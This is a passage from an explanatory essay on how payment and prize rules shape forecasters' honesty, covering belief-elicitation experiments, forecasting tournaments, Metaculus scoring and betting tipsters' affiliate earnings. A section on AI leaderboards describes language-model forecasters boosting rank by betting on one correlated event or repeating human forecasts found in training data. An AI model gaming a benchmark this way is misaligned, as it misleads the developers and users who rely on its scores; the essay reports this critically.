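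Danz and colleagues attribute the misreporting to the odds that participants saw. A participant who knows that the chance of red is 80%, and reports it, has a 96% chance of winning the prize if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%. This lowers her overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but losing 5 points on red to gain 15 on blue looks like a good trade if she doesn't weight them by how likely each colour is. One participant explained that 50% was a good answer because it gave a 75% chance of the prize either way.

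By their rough accounting, 38% of the false reports at chances other than 50% came from the task itself, since they occurred even when people had no information about the odds. About 25% came from people failing to combine the two chances, since the calculator removed that share. The remaining 37% came from something else about the incentives, possibly a preference for insurance. Participants' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported, so the lottery may have removed ordinary risk aversion, as intended, but left other reasons to misreport.

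Danz and colleagues tested the odds on their own by asking 162 people to choose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets, with no mention of forecasting. Participants knew that the red ticket would count with probability 20% or 30%. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the probability was 20%, 51% chose a pair that corresponded to shading a forecast toward 50%, and 20% chose one that corresponded to making it more extreme.

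A different formula wouldn't remove this temptation. Healy points out that under any proper rule, the ratio of gain to loss from a very small change in the report must match the forecaster's odds, or honesty wouldn't be best. For a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely, a very small step toward 50% must gain about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as it loses if it does. Danz and colleagues also tested the ordinary quadratic rule with money payments, and false reports rose from 25.6% to 39.2% when they told people about the incentives.

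Danz and colleagues ran one more version, which began without the odds and told participants after each round what chance of winning their report had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The researchers interpret this as people learning to shade their reports toward the middle, but their figures support that only weakly, because most of the increase was in reports shifted toward the nearest extreme. At chances other than 50%, reports shaded toward the middle rose from 3.1% to 8.7%, while reports shifted toward the nearest extreme rose from 15.4% to 27.5%.

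Shading can also change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which men were more confident than women of winning a contest at adding numbers. When participants weren't shown the odds, men put their chance of coming first about 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. Showing them the odds reduced the gap to 4 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap shrank because men's beliefs were more extreme and so had more room to move toward the middle.

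### Disagreement over the result

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (*Replication Report*) reanalysed the Pittsburgh study's data and confirmed the pull toward the middle, but collected no new reports. Lehmann (*Replication*, 2025) planned a new experiment with 140 participants at a conference but had only eight. Sun (*Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, 2022) found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under a different payment method, and attributed the increase to misunderstanding.

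The main challenge comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They had pairs of people agree on a report, and read the pairs' messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. Of the roughly 60 pairs paid by the lottery, about ten experimented with the calculator, but at most two departed from a belief they had stated. When 12 of 20 marbles were red, 96.6% of people answering alone under the lottery correctly said 60%. That is a mild test, because the temptation to misreport grows as the true probability moves away from 50%, and 60% is still close.

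Healy then ran a looser replication of the Pittsburgh study online with about 500 American adults, and reports that the result didn't reappear. He suggests that the original slider may have encouraged inexact answers. The slider can't be the whole explanation, since the No Information group used it too and gave half as many false reports. Healy also changed the participants, the pictures, the scale of the payments and the calculator, so it's hard to tell which change mattered.

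Healy also tried the linear score, under which someone who thinks an event is 60% likely maximizes their expected score by reporting 100%. In preliminary results from more than 30 people, only one raised the possibility of exaggerating, and that person's partner dismissed it. Healy writes, "I can't get people to lie!!!" If people are about as honest under a rule that rewards lying, their honesty under a proper rule is weak evidence that the rule made them honest, because they may simply be answering the question.

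### Simpler payments, or none

Healy prefers a list of choices. On each of 100 rows, the forecaster chooses between $8 if it rains and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. The computer then picks one row to pay. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, she should bet on rain in the rows that offer less than 70% and take the stated chance in the rows that offer more. If she claimed 80%, she would be betting on rain in the row that offers 75%, even though she thinks rain is only 70% likely. She only has to choose the better option on each row, without combining chances across outcomes.

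The list gives a forecaster half the quadratic lottery's chance of winning, plus a bonus for rain that her report can't affect. If she believes 70% and says 80%, she lowers her chance of winning by half a percentage point, compared with one point under the quadratic lottery. Since the list punishes misreporting less, its advantage is that people can understand it. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends explaining the list in the opening instructions, keeping it off the decision screen and having people type a number.

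Danz and colleagues suggest asking people for less detail. If an experimenter needs to know only which event a person thinks is most likely, he can pay her for naming it correctly. If he needs to know only whether she thinks an event is more than 30% likely, he can ask her that. Such questions make a wrong answer more costly, but like the editor's hit-counting, they don't distinguish a belief of 51% from one of 70%.

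For online studies, it may be better not to pay for accuracy. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the lottery and a method based on the same principle as the choice list with asking without paying for accuracy. Both paid methods took more time and effort and produced less accurate answers, especially the lottery. People who were good with probabilities did better under the second method but not under the lottery. An earlier online comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), found no difference in average accuracy between these methods and a flat fee.

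However, the experimenter supplied the probabilities in these comparisons, so there was little for payment to improve. Payment can help more when people must work to reach a belief. In Healy and Kagel's experiment, people who saw no payment details did as well as the others on easy questions and worst on hard ones. Asking without payment doesn't guarantee honesty either. In *Belief elicitation under competing motivations*, Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue found that people who gave nothing to charity reported that few others gave, which made their own choice look normal. A simple payment for accuracy didn't reduce the bias.

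### When the forecaster gains if it rains

A forecaster with money riding on the event can use her report as insurance. Suppose the forecaster with square-root utility also sells umbrellas and will make $100 if it rains. She now has less money on dry days, so she wants the forecasting fee to be higher then. Under the quadratic rule with a $100 maximum, her best report falls from 65% to about 58%. If she sells ice cream instead and makes $100 when it stays dry, her best report rises to about 74%, above her true belief. A buyer who had used dice to measure how much she usually shades her reports would correct both of these reports wrongly.

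Paying her in chances to win a prize doesn't solve this. If the prize is $100 and she already has $100 from umbrellas when it rains, the prize adds 4.1 to her utility on a rainy day and 10 on a dry one. Her best report is 49%, further from the truth than under the quadratic rule. The lottery removes the risk in the fee, but the prize is still worth less to her when it rains. Only a forecaster who doesn't care about risk can ignore a side stake that her report can't affect.

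People seem to use their forecasts to insure their choices in other paid tasks less than they could. Healy's survey of the evidence lists an experiment by Blanco and colleagues in 2010 that found no sign of this, and one by Armantier and Treich in 2013 that found very little.

Side stakes needn't involve money. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli studied people's beliefs about their own performance, using a method like the choice list. Stating a higher belief means betting on one's own ability in more rows and on a random draw in fewer. Participants liked betting on themselves, and reported beliefs 18% higher than their true ones. This and other motives unrelated to money accounted for at least 68% of their apparent overconfidence.

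### From the laboratory to working forecasters

The Pittsburgh sessions lasted 71 minutes and paid about $20, including $8 for turning up. Each participant made three guesses per round for ten rounds, and only one guess in each of two rounds counted for money. Someone who believed 80% but reported 70% therefore lost half a cent on average. The experiment shows that many people will give up half a cent for a report that feels safer, but it didn't test stakes as large as a month's salary. Larger payments make misreporting more expensive, but they also give a risk-averse forecaster more reason to choose a safer report.

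In the main comparison, participants only had to copy a number from the screen, whereas a forecaster has to work it out. The participants' later guesses in Danz and colleagues' experiment were a little closer to forecasting, because they had to revise their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. When the correct answer was neither near 50% nor near certainty, 11.6% of those who saw the odds answered exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% of those who didn't.

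Still, Schotter and Trevino (2013) concluded from a survey of the field, *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, that reports from such experiments carry real information about what people believe. In one of the experiments Healy lists, players chose the best response to their own stated beliefs about an opponent 69.4% of the time.

The students in Pittsburgh also had little chance to learn from experience that honest reports earn more on average, because they answered only thirty questions and the difference can take hundreds to show.

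## What happens when prizes go only to the best scores?

Suppose two forecasters compete for a single prize, which goes to whoever has the better Brier score on whether it rains tomorrow. In this example, adapted from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes the chance of rain is 80%, and the other believes and reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, she wins only if it stays dry, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins if it rains, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

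It makes no difference whether she says 91% or 100%, since both win on the same days. But if he expects her to go above 90%, he will want to go higher, and they can only stop at 100%. If both say 100%, they tie whatever the weather. Neither gains by lowering their forecast. She, for example, would be giving up an even chance of the prize for the 20% chance that it stays dry. The buyer ends up with two forecasts of certain rain, though both forecasters have doubts.

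A fairly small prize for coming first can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Suppose the buyer pays each of two forecasters $100 minus $100 times the Brier score, plus a bonus to the one with the better score. One forecaster believes the probability is 80%, and her rival reports a figure between 80% and 91%. Reporting 91% instead of 80% costs her $1.21 on average but raises her chance of the bonus by 60 percentage points, so any bonus above about $2 makes exaggerating worthwhile. Lichtendahl and Winkler studied this kind of mixed reward in 2007, for two forecasters and one event. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the 2007 study showed that forecasters who care about rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

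With more rivals, an honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, imagine an event whose true probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses, even though her forecast is exactly right. She can raise her chance to 50% by saying 0% or 100%. When forecasters predict a quantity instead of a probability, one can gain by moving slightly away from the others. Suppose the quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If three forecasters all say 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them moves to just below 0.5, that forecaster wins nearly half the time.

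At least one real contestant has done this sort of calculation and won. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, runs one each year in which entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams in the American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which were the places that won prizes.

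### Do more questions cure the problem?

Many people assume that these tricks work only in short contests, because luck evens out over many questions. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) calls this folklore and quotes a 2019 paper by David Aldous: "in the long run it is best to be 'honest.'"

Frongillo and colleagues count the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions for the basketball contest's 442 entrants, which overstates the contest's length. That figure is the number of possible pairings among 68 teams, but a knockout tournament of that size has only 67 games, so most of the forecasts were about games that were never played.

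Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest in which a forecaster who knew the exact odds competed against 30 others on five numerical questions, with prizes for the top three. She won a prize 13.5% of the time by being honest, not much better than the 9.7% she would get if all 31 were equally likely to win one. Distorting two of her five forecasts raised her chance to 17.3%. The gain from distortion shrank fairly quickly as questions were added, and once a contest had about ten, she gained much less from distorting a single forecast.

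However, Monroe and colleagues show that the folklore does not hold in general, and that a forecaster who is far ahead should move her reports toward 50% instead of extremizing. In their model, one forecaster knows the probability of each event. Suppose it is always either 70% or 30%. Her rivals know only that the two are equally common, so they always say 50%. She gets a hit whenever the outcome she thought more likely occurs. She beats a rival if her share of hits is more than halfway from 50% to the probability she reports for that outcome. She therefore needs hits on more than 60% of the questions if she honestly says 70%, but only on more than 55% if she says 60%.

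Over 32 questions, that means she needs at least 20 hits to win if she reports honestly, and 18 if she shades her forecasts to 60%. She expects about 22, so she wins 87% of the time with honest forecasts and 97% of the time with shaded ones. Shading lowers her average score but makes a very low score less likely, much as a football team that is ahead slows the game down to protect its lead.

Adding questions doesn't bring a forecaster's best report closer to her belief. In one case that Monroe and colleagues work out, she believes 90% on each of at least 32 questions. Cutting every forecast to 70% then gives her a better chance of winning than keeping her forecasts within about 4 points of her beliefs, provided her rivals also stay close to theirs. But the advantage can be tiny: over 32 questions against rivals who say 50%, she wins about 99.92% of the time with honest forecasts and more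 than 99.99% with forecasts of 70%. With a $10,000 prize, that adds about $8 to her expected winnings. A long contest may therefore still get honest forecasts from its leader, because she has so little to gain from misreporting.

Her rivals have the opposite incentive. Monroe and colleagues find that, with one question and two forecasters, the informed forecaster should claim certainty and the ignorant one should pick 0% or 100% at random. If the informed forecaster believes the probability is 70%, her rival wins 40% of the time by guessing this way, compared with 30% if he admits that he doesn't know.

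Two forecasters can be nearly honest if they are evenly matched and neither can predict the other's score well. Each one's chance of winning then rises with their total score along an S-shaped curve. Near the middle, where the contest is close, the curve is almost straight. Each extra point adds about the same to the chance of winning, so the best plan is to maximize the expected score by forecasting honestly. The curve bends toward the ends, so a forecaster who is well ahead plays safe and one who is well behind gambles.

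Monroe and colleagues prove that two such forecasters report close to their beliefs if each has roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning. The limit they prove on misreporting shrinks as questions are added, but halving it takes about sixteen times as many questions. A long contest also favors the more skilled forecaster, so two forecasters of unequal skill are no longer evenly matched.

This result probably doesn't extend to a large contest, even one full of equally good forecasters. Each of them has to beat the luckiest of the others, which again favours extreme reports. Monroe and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and note that it fits what winners have done. They suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, because people who don't know they are far ahead or far behind have less reason to adjust their reports.

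### Can exaggerated forecasts help the buyer?

A buyer who averages the forecasts may do better if the contestants exaggerate. Suppose five forecasters start with a 50% chance of rain. They all see the same satellite image, and each also makes a local observation that the others don't see. If each piece of evidence independently favours rain by 3 to 2, each forecaster believes 69%, so the average is also 69%. But the six pieces of evidence together justify 92%. The average is too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the evidence, and contestants who exaggerate move it towards 92%.

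In 2013, Lichtendahl and colleagues analysed a model in which forecasters share some evidence and hold some privately. As Witkowski and colleagues summarize it, the simple average of gamed forecasts was more accurate than that of honest ones. However, the buyer can exaggerate the combined forecast himself. The Good Judgment Project did this, and might have moved a forecast of 70% to 85%, for example. Witkowski and colleagues note that the best methods of this kind consistently beat simple averages in practice and can take advantage of honest reports. A buyer who receives gamed forecasts has to guess how much exaggeration they already contain.

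### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy unless it picks the winner partly at random. If the only question is whether it will rain, and rَivals' forecasts are fixed, then without randomness each report wins always, only if it rains, only if it stays dry, or never. Since a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, some of them must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of these has the same chance of winning by reporting another. Adding questions increases the number of cases, but it stays finite, so the same argument applies.

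Their solution is the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. It scores each forecast as 1 minus the Brier score, and then draws the winner of the prize from all n contestants with these probabilities:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

For the forecasters who believe 80% and 90%, the table shows her chances if he reports honestly.

| She says | ELF: wins if rain | ELF: wins if dry | ELF: overall | Best score wins: overall |
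|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 20% |
| 91% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 49.9% | 80% |
| 100% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% | 80% |

Under ELF, a forecaster does best by reporting honestly. ELF only subtracts her rivals' scores, which her report can't affect, so her chance of winning rises with her own expected score. Like the lottery in the Pittsburgh experiment, ELF rewards forecasters with chances of a prize, so risk aversion shouldn't matter. But contestants who study the odds might still report something other than what they believe.

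When a contest is designed to reward honest forecasts, the better forecaster may win only slightly more often than a worse one. If the true chance of rain is 90%, a forecaster who says 90% beats a rival who is 10 points off only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other such contest between two forecasters on one question picks the better one more often. In a larger field of n contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. Among 100 contestants, a perfect forecaster whose rivals are all completely wrong wins just 2% of the time.

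Forecasters have a reason to misreport if each one's chance of winning is simply her score divided by the sum of all the scores. In a counterexample from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 50% and knows that her rival will say 100%. If she reports 50%, she scores 0.75 whether or not it rains. If it rains, her rival scores 1, so her chance of winning is 0.75/1.75, or 43%. If it stays dry, he scores 0 and she is certain to win. If she reports 80% instead, her chance of winning when it rains rises to 49%, and she is still certain to win when it stays dry. Her overall chance rises from 71% to 74%. The sum of the scores depends on whether it rains, so dividing by it has the same effect as multiplying a proper scoring rule by a factor that depends on the outcome, which makes the rule improper. Some reinforcement-learning methods also subtract and divide scores,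 so they may have the same problem.

ELF can handle several questions by picking one at random and holding the lottery on that question alone. This keeps forecasters honest even if the questions are related, but the 2/n limit still applies. Another version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery on every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As independent questions are added, luck matters less and the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. But honesty is the best strategy under I-ELF only if contestants believe the questions are independent.

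The number of questions needed can be very large. Frongillo and colleagues measure a forecaster's inaccuracy by the average squared gap between her beliefs and the true probabilities. The table uses their formulas to give the number of questions proven to be enough for a contest to choose, with 95% confidence, someone whose inaccuracy is within 0.1 of the best contestant's.

| Contest | 100 contestants | 10,000 contestants |
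|---|---|---|
| Best score wins, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| I-ELF | 444,000 | 68 million |
| Exponential lottery | 166,000 | 258,000 |

Frongillo and colleagues propose an exponential lottery, based on a machine-learning method called multiplicative weights. Each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to e raised to the power of η times her total score, where η (eta) is a small number that the organiser picks. When η is small, each extra point changes a contestant's chance by nearly the same amount, so reporting her true beliefs is close to her best strategy. They prove that she should never report a probability more than 4η from her belief. If η is 0.01, for example, she should stay within 4 percentage points.

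The same small η means that skill raises a contestant's chance of winning only slowly. At η = 0.01, she needs a lead of 100 points over a rival to be 2.7 times as likely to win. If her Brier score is better by 0.05 per question, building that lead takes 2,000 questions. The exponential lottery handles extra contestants far better than I-ELF, but the guarantees for both require many more questions than any ordinary tournament has. Both may work with fewer in practice, since the proofs cover the worst case.

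### Scoring forecasters against the best of their peers

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no meaningful contest that has used either kind of lottery. They think one important reason is that the lotteries rely on randomness. They propose instead to remove some of the luck already present in contests. If an event has a 5% chance and happens anyway, a forecaster who sensibly said 6% gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88, while one who foolishly said 90% does well. They prove that if organisers could score forecasts against the true probability, honesty would be each contestant's best response to honest rivals for a broad range of beliefs, even if only the winner got a prize.

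Nobody knows the true probability, so WOMAC (short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd") uses an estimate instead. It finds the peers whose forecasts best matched the outcomes, averages their forecasts on each question, and scores every contestant by the squared distance between the contestant's forecast and that average. In the data Srinivasan and colleagues examined, averaging roughly the top 5% worked best.

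They tested it on a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, using the 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions. They scored everyone on a random set of up to 40 questions and set aside ten others. People's WOMAC scores on the first set predicted their Brier scores on the other ten better than their Brier scores on the first set did. The same was true of 304 forecasters in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. WOMAC seems better than the Brier score at finding skilled forecasters in a contest of realistic length.

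The evidence about honesty is much weaker. People made these forecasts under other rules, and Srinivasan and colleagues have no proof that honest forecasting is the best strategy under WOMAC. Contestants might try to guess what the top forecasters will say, which is a worry with any scheme that scores forecasters against each other. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that real outcomes decide who counts as a top forecaster. But a contestant who is right about something all the top forecasters missed will still score poorly on it.

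### How Good Judgment scored its forecasters

The Good Judgment Project awarded its "superforecaster" title by Brier score. Good Judgment Open, a related public website, became another way to earn the title for people who made more than 100 forecasts and finished in the top 2%.

Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper, even for a forecaster who didn't care about beating anyone. It averaged the Brier score over the days that a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed and the few days before it made up the whole average, but if the event never happened, those same days were only a small part of it.

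In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. If it hasn't happened by then, it never will, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. Her expected penalty is

0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r².

This is lowest when r is 74%, although she believes 10%. The first two weeks count 26 times as much if the event happens, so she does best to multiply her odds of 1 to 9 by 26. The distortion can be even larger for longer questions. If she sees a 1% chance that an event will happen on the first day of a two-year question, and none after that, her best report for that day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, but their own formula gives 88%.)

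They point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the crowd's early forecasts were too high, as you would expect from this incentive. They don't think people inflated their forecasts deliberately, and a single question is weak evidence. The flaw is easy to fix. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the forecasting site Metaculus spreads each score over the whole planned life of a question and gives zero for any days after an early result.

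When forecasters are scored against the crowd, using their average score again rewards skipping questions, while using their total encourages them to answer every question, if necessary by copying. Suppose half the crowd forecasts a 60% chance of rain and the other half 80%. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can copy the average, 70%. If it rains, she gets a Brier score of 0.09, while the others average 0.10. If it stays dry, she gets 0.49 and they average 0.50. Either way, she beats their average by 0.01. In 2021, at least one of the top ten people on Metaculus's points leaderboard had done worse per question than the crowd's forecast.

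Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know, because a rival can use it. Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, and so few people explained their forecasts in the first round that the organisers required three comments. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prizes, after realising that it was better for them not to share. A buyer who wants reasons as well as probabilities may therefore have to pay for the reasons separately.

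### How Metaculus divides its prizes

Metaculus's Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of the others on the same question. For example, if she gives a 70% chance of rain and all the others give 60%, she gets 15 points if it rains and loses 29 if it doesn't. Metaculus ranks forecasters by their total points across all questions. Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of that total, and people with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus uses this formula for its competitions unless a competition's own page gives different rules.

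In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain gives an example of a tournament with 30 questions and $1,000 in prizes. An excellent forecaster averages 40 points per question, for a total of 1,200, and wins $762. An equally good one who joins halfway through gets 600 points and $190. A third averages 10 points and wins $48, and two forecasters with negative totals win nothing. Since June 2025, Metaculus has paid no prize below $50, so the third forecaster would now win nothing.

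This formula replaced an earlier one in March 2024. The old formula raised e to the power of a forecaster's total, and sometimes gave one person more than 90% of the money. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain applied several formulas to past tournaments. The top forecaster would have taken an average of 41% of the money under the old formula and 21% under the new one. Metaculus also considered paying forecasters in proportion to their totals, which would have been closest to paying people their scores. It rejected this because everyone's share would have been very small, and it wanted to reward excellence.

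Metaculus describes the new method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. That seems about right for a forecaster who is doing well. Squaring a forecaster's total score rewards variability as well as a high average, because the average of a squared number equals the square of its average plus its variance. Suppose she believes 70%, the others say 60%, and she expects 1,200 points from her other questions. Ignoring the effect on other people's shares, her best report is about 71%. If she expects only 300 points, it is about 75%, but even then the exaggeration increases her expected prize by only about 0.2%. Someone who expects a negative total has much more reason to gamble, since she can win a prize only if she does unexpectedly well. A forecaster just below the $50 minimum has a similar reason.

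Despite their faulty incentives, such tournaments have produced accurate forecasts. The Good Judgment Project competed against other research teams in a tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. According to Good Judgment's own figures, cited by Sempere and Lawsen, its superforecasters' median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team's. They reckon that even if the project gained a 10% to 20% advantage by exploiting a faulty scoring rule, it would have won without that advantage. This doesn't show that rank prizes made the forecasts accurate, because the project also selected, trained and teamed up its forecasters and combined their forecasts statistically. But the prizes evidently didn't prevent accurate forecasts, perhaps because most contestants simply try to answer the question, as people did in Healy's experiments even when exaggerating would have paid.

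### Leaderboards for AI forecasters

Developers compare AI forecasters on sets of questions called benchmarks, and the top place brings publicity, much as a prize does. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model can improve its chance of coming first by betting on one big event. Suppose it is 2023, the next US presidential election looks like an even contest between candidates A and B, and a benchmark asks about 100 political events in 2025. Each event has a 90% chance of happening if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. A model that gives its honest forecast of 50% for every event gets a Brier score of 0.25. A model that bets on A and forecasts 90% for every event can expect a score of 0.09 if A wins and 0.73 if B wins. Its average of 0.41 is much worse than the honest model's score, but it has a 50% chance of finishing far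 ahead.

Asking more questions about the same election doesn't help, because all 100 answers depend on one event. Repairs that rely on independent questions fail for the same reason. A developer who can enter two models could even bet on a different candidate with each, so that one is bound to pick the winner. The gamble can also happen without anyone planning it. If a developer tries many versions of a model and keeps the highest-ranked one, that version may well have just happened to bet on the right candidate.

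Copying the crowd is also a problem on these leaderboards. Paleka and colleagues note that many benchmark questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, so a model may find human forecasts in its training data or search results. If it matches human accuracy, it may only have repeated those forecasts. Metaculus tries to prevent copying in its tournaments by hiding the crowd's forecast for a period after many questions open.

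People and AI systems now enter some of the same contests. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* offers $10,000 in prizes and is open to bots. Its topics include US politics, AI and international affairs, and it ranks everyone on the forecasts they had in place on January 17. The outcomes of such questions can share a cause, and a contestant who makes several forecasts that depend on that cause can't change their ranking by revising them after that date.

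Metaculus's usual prize formula would still tempt forecasters to gamble. In the election example, if everyone else says 50%, an honest forecast of 50% earns no points and no money. The gambling model averages 37 points per question if its candidate wins, close to the score of the excellent forecaster in Sylvain's example. If its candidate loses, it averages minus 139 points per question, but it loses no money for a negative total. To limit such bets, Metaculus typically gives less weight to questions it finds highly correlated with others in the same tournament.

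## What do tipsters, influencers and pundits get paid for?

Betting tipsters recommend bets, usually without stating a probability, but each tip implies one. Someone who recommends a horse at 5 to 1 (a £10 bet wins £50) implies that its chance of winning is better than one in six, the chance at which the bet would break even on average. Followers could therefore judge a tipster by calculating what they would have made or lost by betting the same amount on every tip. Tipsters' pay depends only loosely on that return, and under one common arrangement they earn more when it is worse.

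### Subscriptions, sign-up fees and a share of the losses

Some tipsters charge a monthly subscription. Subscribers can leave if the tips lose, which gives the tipster some reason to be accurate. But they pay before they know the results, and it can take hundreds of bets to tell a good tipster from a lucky one.

Other tipsters give their tips away and earn money from bookmakers as "affiliates". The tipster posts a link beside the tip, and the bookmaker pays the tipster when a follower uses the link to open an account or make a first deposit. A fixed sign-up fee rewards tips that attract new customers, whether or not the bets win.

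The bookmaker may instead pay the tipster a share of the new customer's losses. The BBC reported a typical share of about 30% in *The social media tipsters who win when you lose* (2016). Hing, Rockloff and colleagues found that this was the most widely used arrangement in Australia, with shares of 25% to 40% for as long as the customer keeps betting (*Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm*, 2024). The table shows what a 30% share is worth if followers bet only on the tips.

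| Average result of the tips | Followers, per £10 staked | Tipster, per £10 staked |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 20% | lose £2.00 | earns 60p |
| Lose 12% | lose £1.20 | earns 36p |
| Break even | nothing | nothing |
| Gain 5% | gain 50p | 15p deducted from future earnings |

A tipster whose followers win doesn't have to pay the bookmaker, but usually earns nothing more until their later losses have offset those winnings. Some bookmakers instead reset the balance to zero each month, according to The Irish Times article *How online tipsters make a profit when punters lose*. Like forgiving a forecaster's worst scores, this rewards gambling. Suppose followers stake a total of £1,000 on one tip a month, at odds that exactly match its chance of winning. If the tip is an even bet, the tipster earns £300 in the half of months when it loses and nothing in the others, an average of £150 a month. If it is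 a 103-to-1 long shot, it loses in nearly every month, so the tipster earns £300 in nearly every month, an average of £297. The followers break even in the long run in both cases.

The Irish Times found a tipping firm with almost 600,000 Twitter followers promoting an accumulator at those odds. An accumulator combines several bets and pays only if they all win. Accumulators also tend to cost followers more. If a bookmaker keeps an average of 5% of each single bet, it keeps about 18.5% of a four-bet accumulator, and a tipster on a 30% share of followers' losses earns 56p per £10 staked instead of 15p. An employee of a large tipping company told the newspaper that accumulators were the most popular bets because they promise the biggest winnings. The company made €70,000 to €90,000 a month from customers' losses.

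Some tipsters may tip losers on purpose, but they don't need to in order to profit from their followers' losses. A 19-year-old tipster told the BBC that he had seen others encourage followers to keep reinvesting their winnings, from £25 towards £1,000, and then deliberately tip a loser at the end. But another tipster, InPlay Man, pointed out to The Irish Times that losers are as hard to pick as winners. The bookmaker's margin makes most bets lose money on average, so a tipster can profit by recommending many bets, or bets with large margins. The tipster's share also covers everything the customer loses on the account, including on bets unrelated to the tips, so even good tips can be profitable if they attract customers.

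Joseph Buchdahl, a betting analyst who earns affiliate income and says so on his website, defended the arrangement to The Irish Times. If a customer is going to lose €100 anyway, he asked, what difference does it make if €30 of it goes to an affiliate? This is a fair defence if affiliates don't change how much people bet. Hing and colleagues have some evidence that betting promotions make people bet more. They asked 99 regular bettors to opt out of bookmakers' direct messages for two weeks, and those bettors spent 39% less than 150 others who stayed opted in. But the messages came from bookmakers, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of affiliates' tips.

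### Why would anyone sell a winning method?

A tipster with a winning method may prefer selling tips to betting, because bookmakers often limit the stakes they accept, and the tipster may have little money or dislike risk. Suppose a method gains 2% of stakes on average, and bookmakers let its owner place 40 bets of £50 a month. Betting earns the owner an average of £40 a month. Selling the tips to 500 subscribers for £20 a month each earns £10,000, and subscribers who place the same bets still gain an average of £20 after paying for the tips.

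This works only if the odds don't change. If all 500 subscribers bet £50 on the same team, the bookmaker receives £25,000 in bets and cuts the odds. For a team with a 51% chance of winning, a bet that returns £2.00 per pound staked gains 2% on average. If the return falls to £1.96, the gain disappears.

Admati and Pfleiderer studied the same problem for stock-market information in *A Monopolistic Market for Information* (1986). When buyers trade on the information, prices move and reveal some of it to everyone else, which makes it less valuable to each buyer. They found that the seller may therefore earn the most by adding random errors to the information, with different errors for different buyers, so even an informed seller can have a reason to sell a worse forecast than his own.

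Someone with no method can also collect £10,000 a month by persuading 500 people to subscribe. A skilled bettor who sells tips loses part of his advantage as the odds move, but an unskilled one has no advantage to lose. Unskilled bettors therefore have at least as much reason to sell tips. A buyer can't infer much from a tipster's willingness to sell, so he has to look at the tipster's record.

### How to get a perfect record without skill

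Ten events, each with two equally likely outcomes, can turn out in 1,024 ways. Someone who opens 1,024 accounts and has each one tip a different combination will have one account that was right every time, ten that were right nine times and 45 that were right eight times. The owner can delete the rest and sell subscriptions to the best, even though the perfect account's next tip still has a 50% chance of winning.

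The same thing can happen without fraud. If 1,024 honest people each guess ten results at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten right. That person may sincerely believe they have skill, and the people who did badly are likely to give up or go unnoticed.

A single account can also improve its apparent record by reporting mainly its winners. *Assessing the bets advertised on Twitter by gambling operators and gambling affiliates* (Houghton and Moss, 2023) recorded every bet that five bookmakers and five affiliates advertised over two weeks in September 2019. Just under 20% of the bets won. The affiliates posted the results of just over 20% of winning bets but just under 2% of losing ones. At those rates, 1,000 tips would produce about 40 reports of wins and 16 of losses, so a follower who relied on the reports would think the affiliates were right about 70% of the time.

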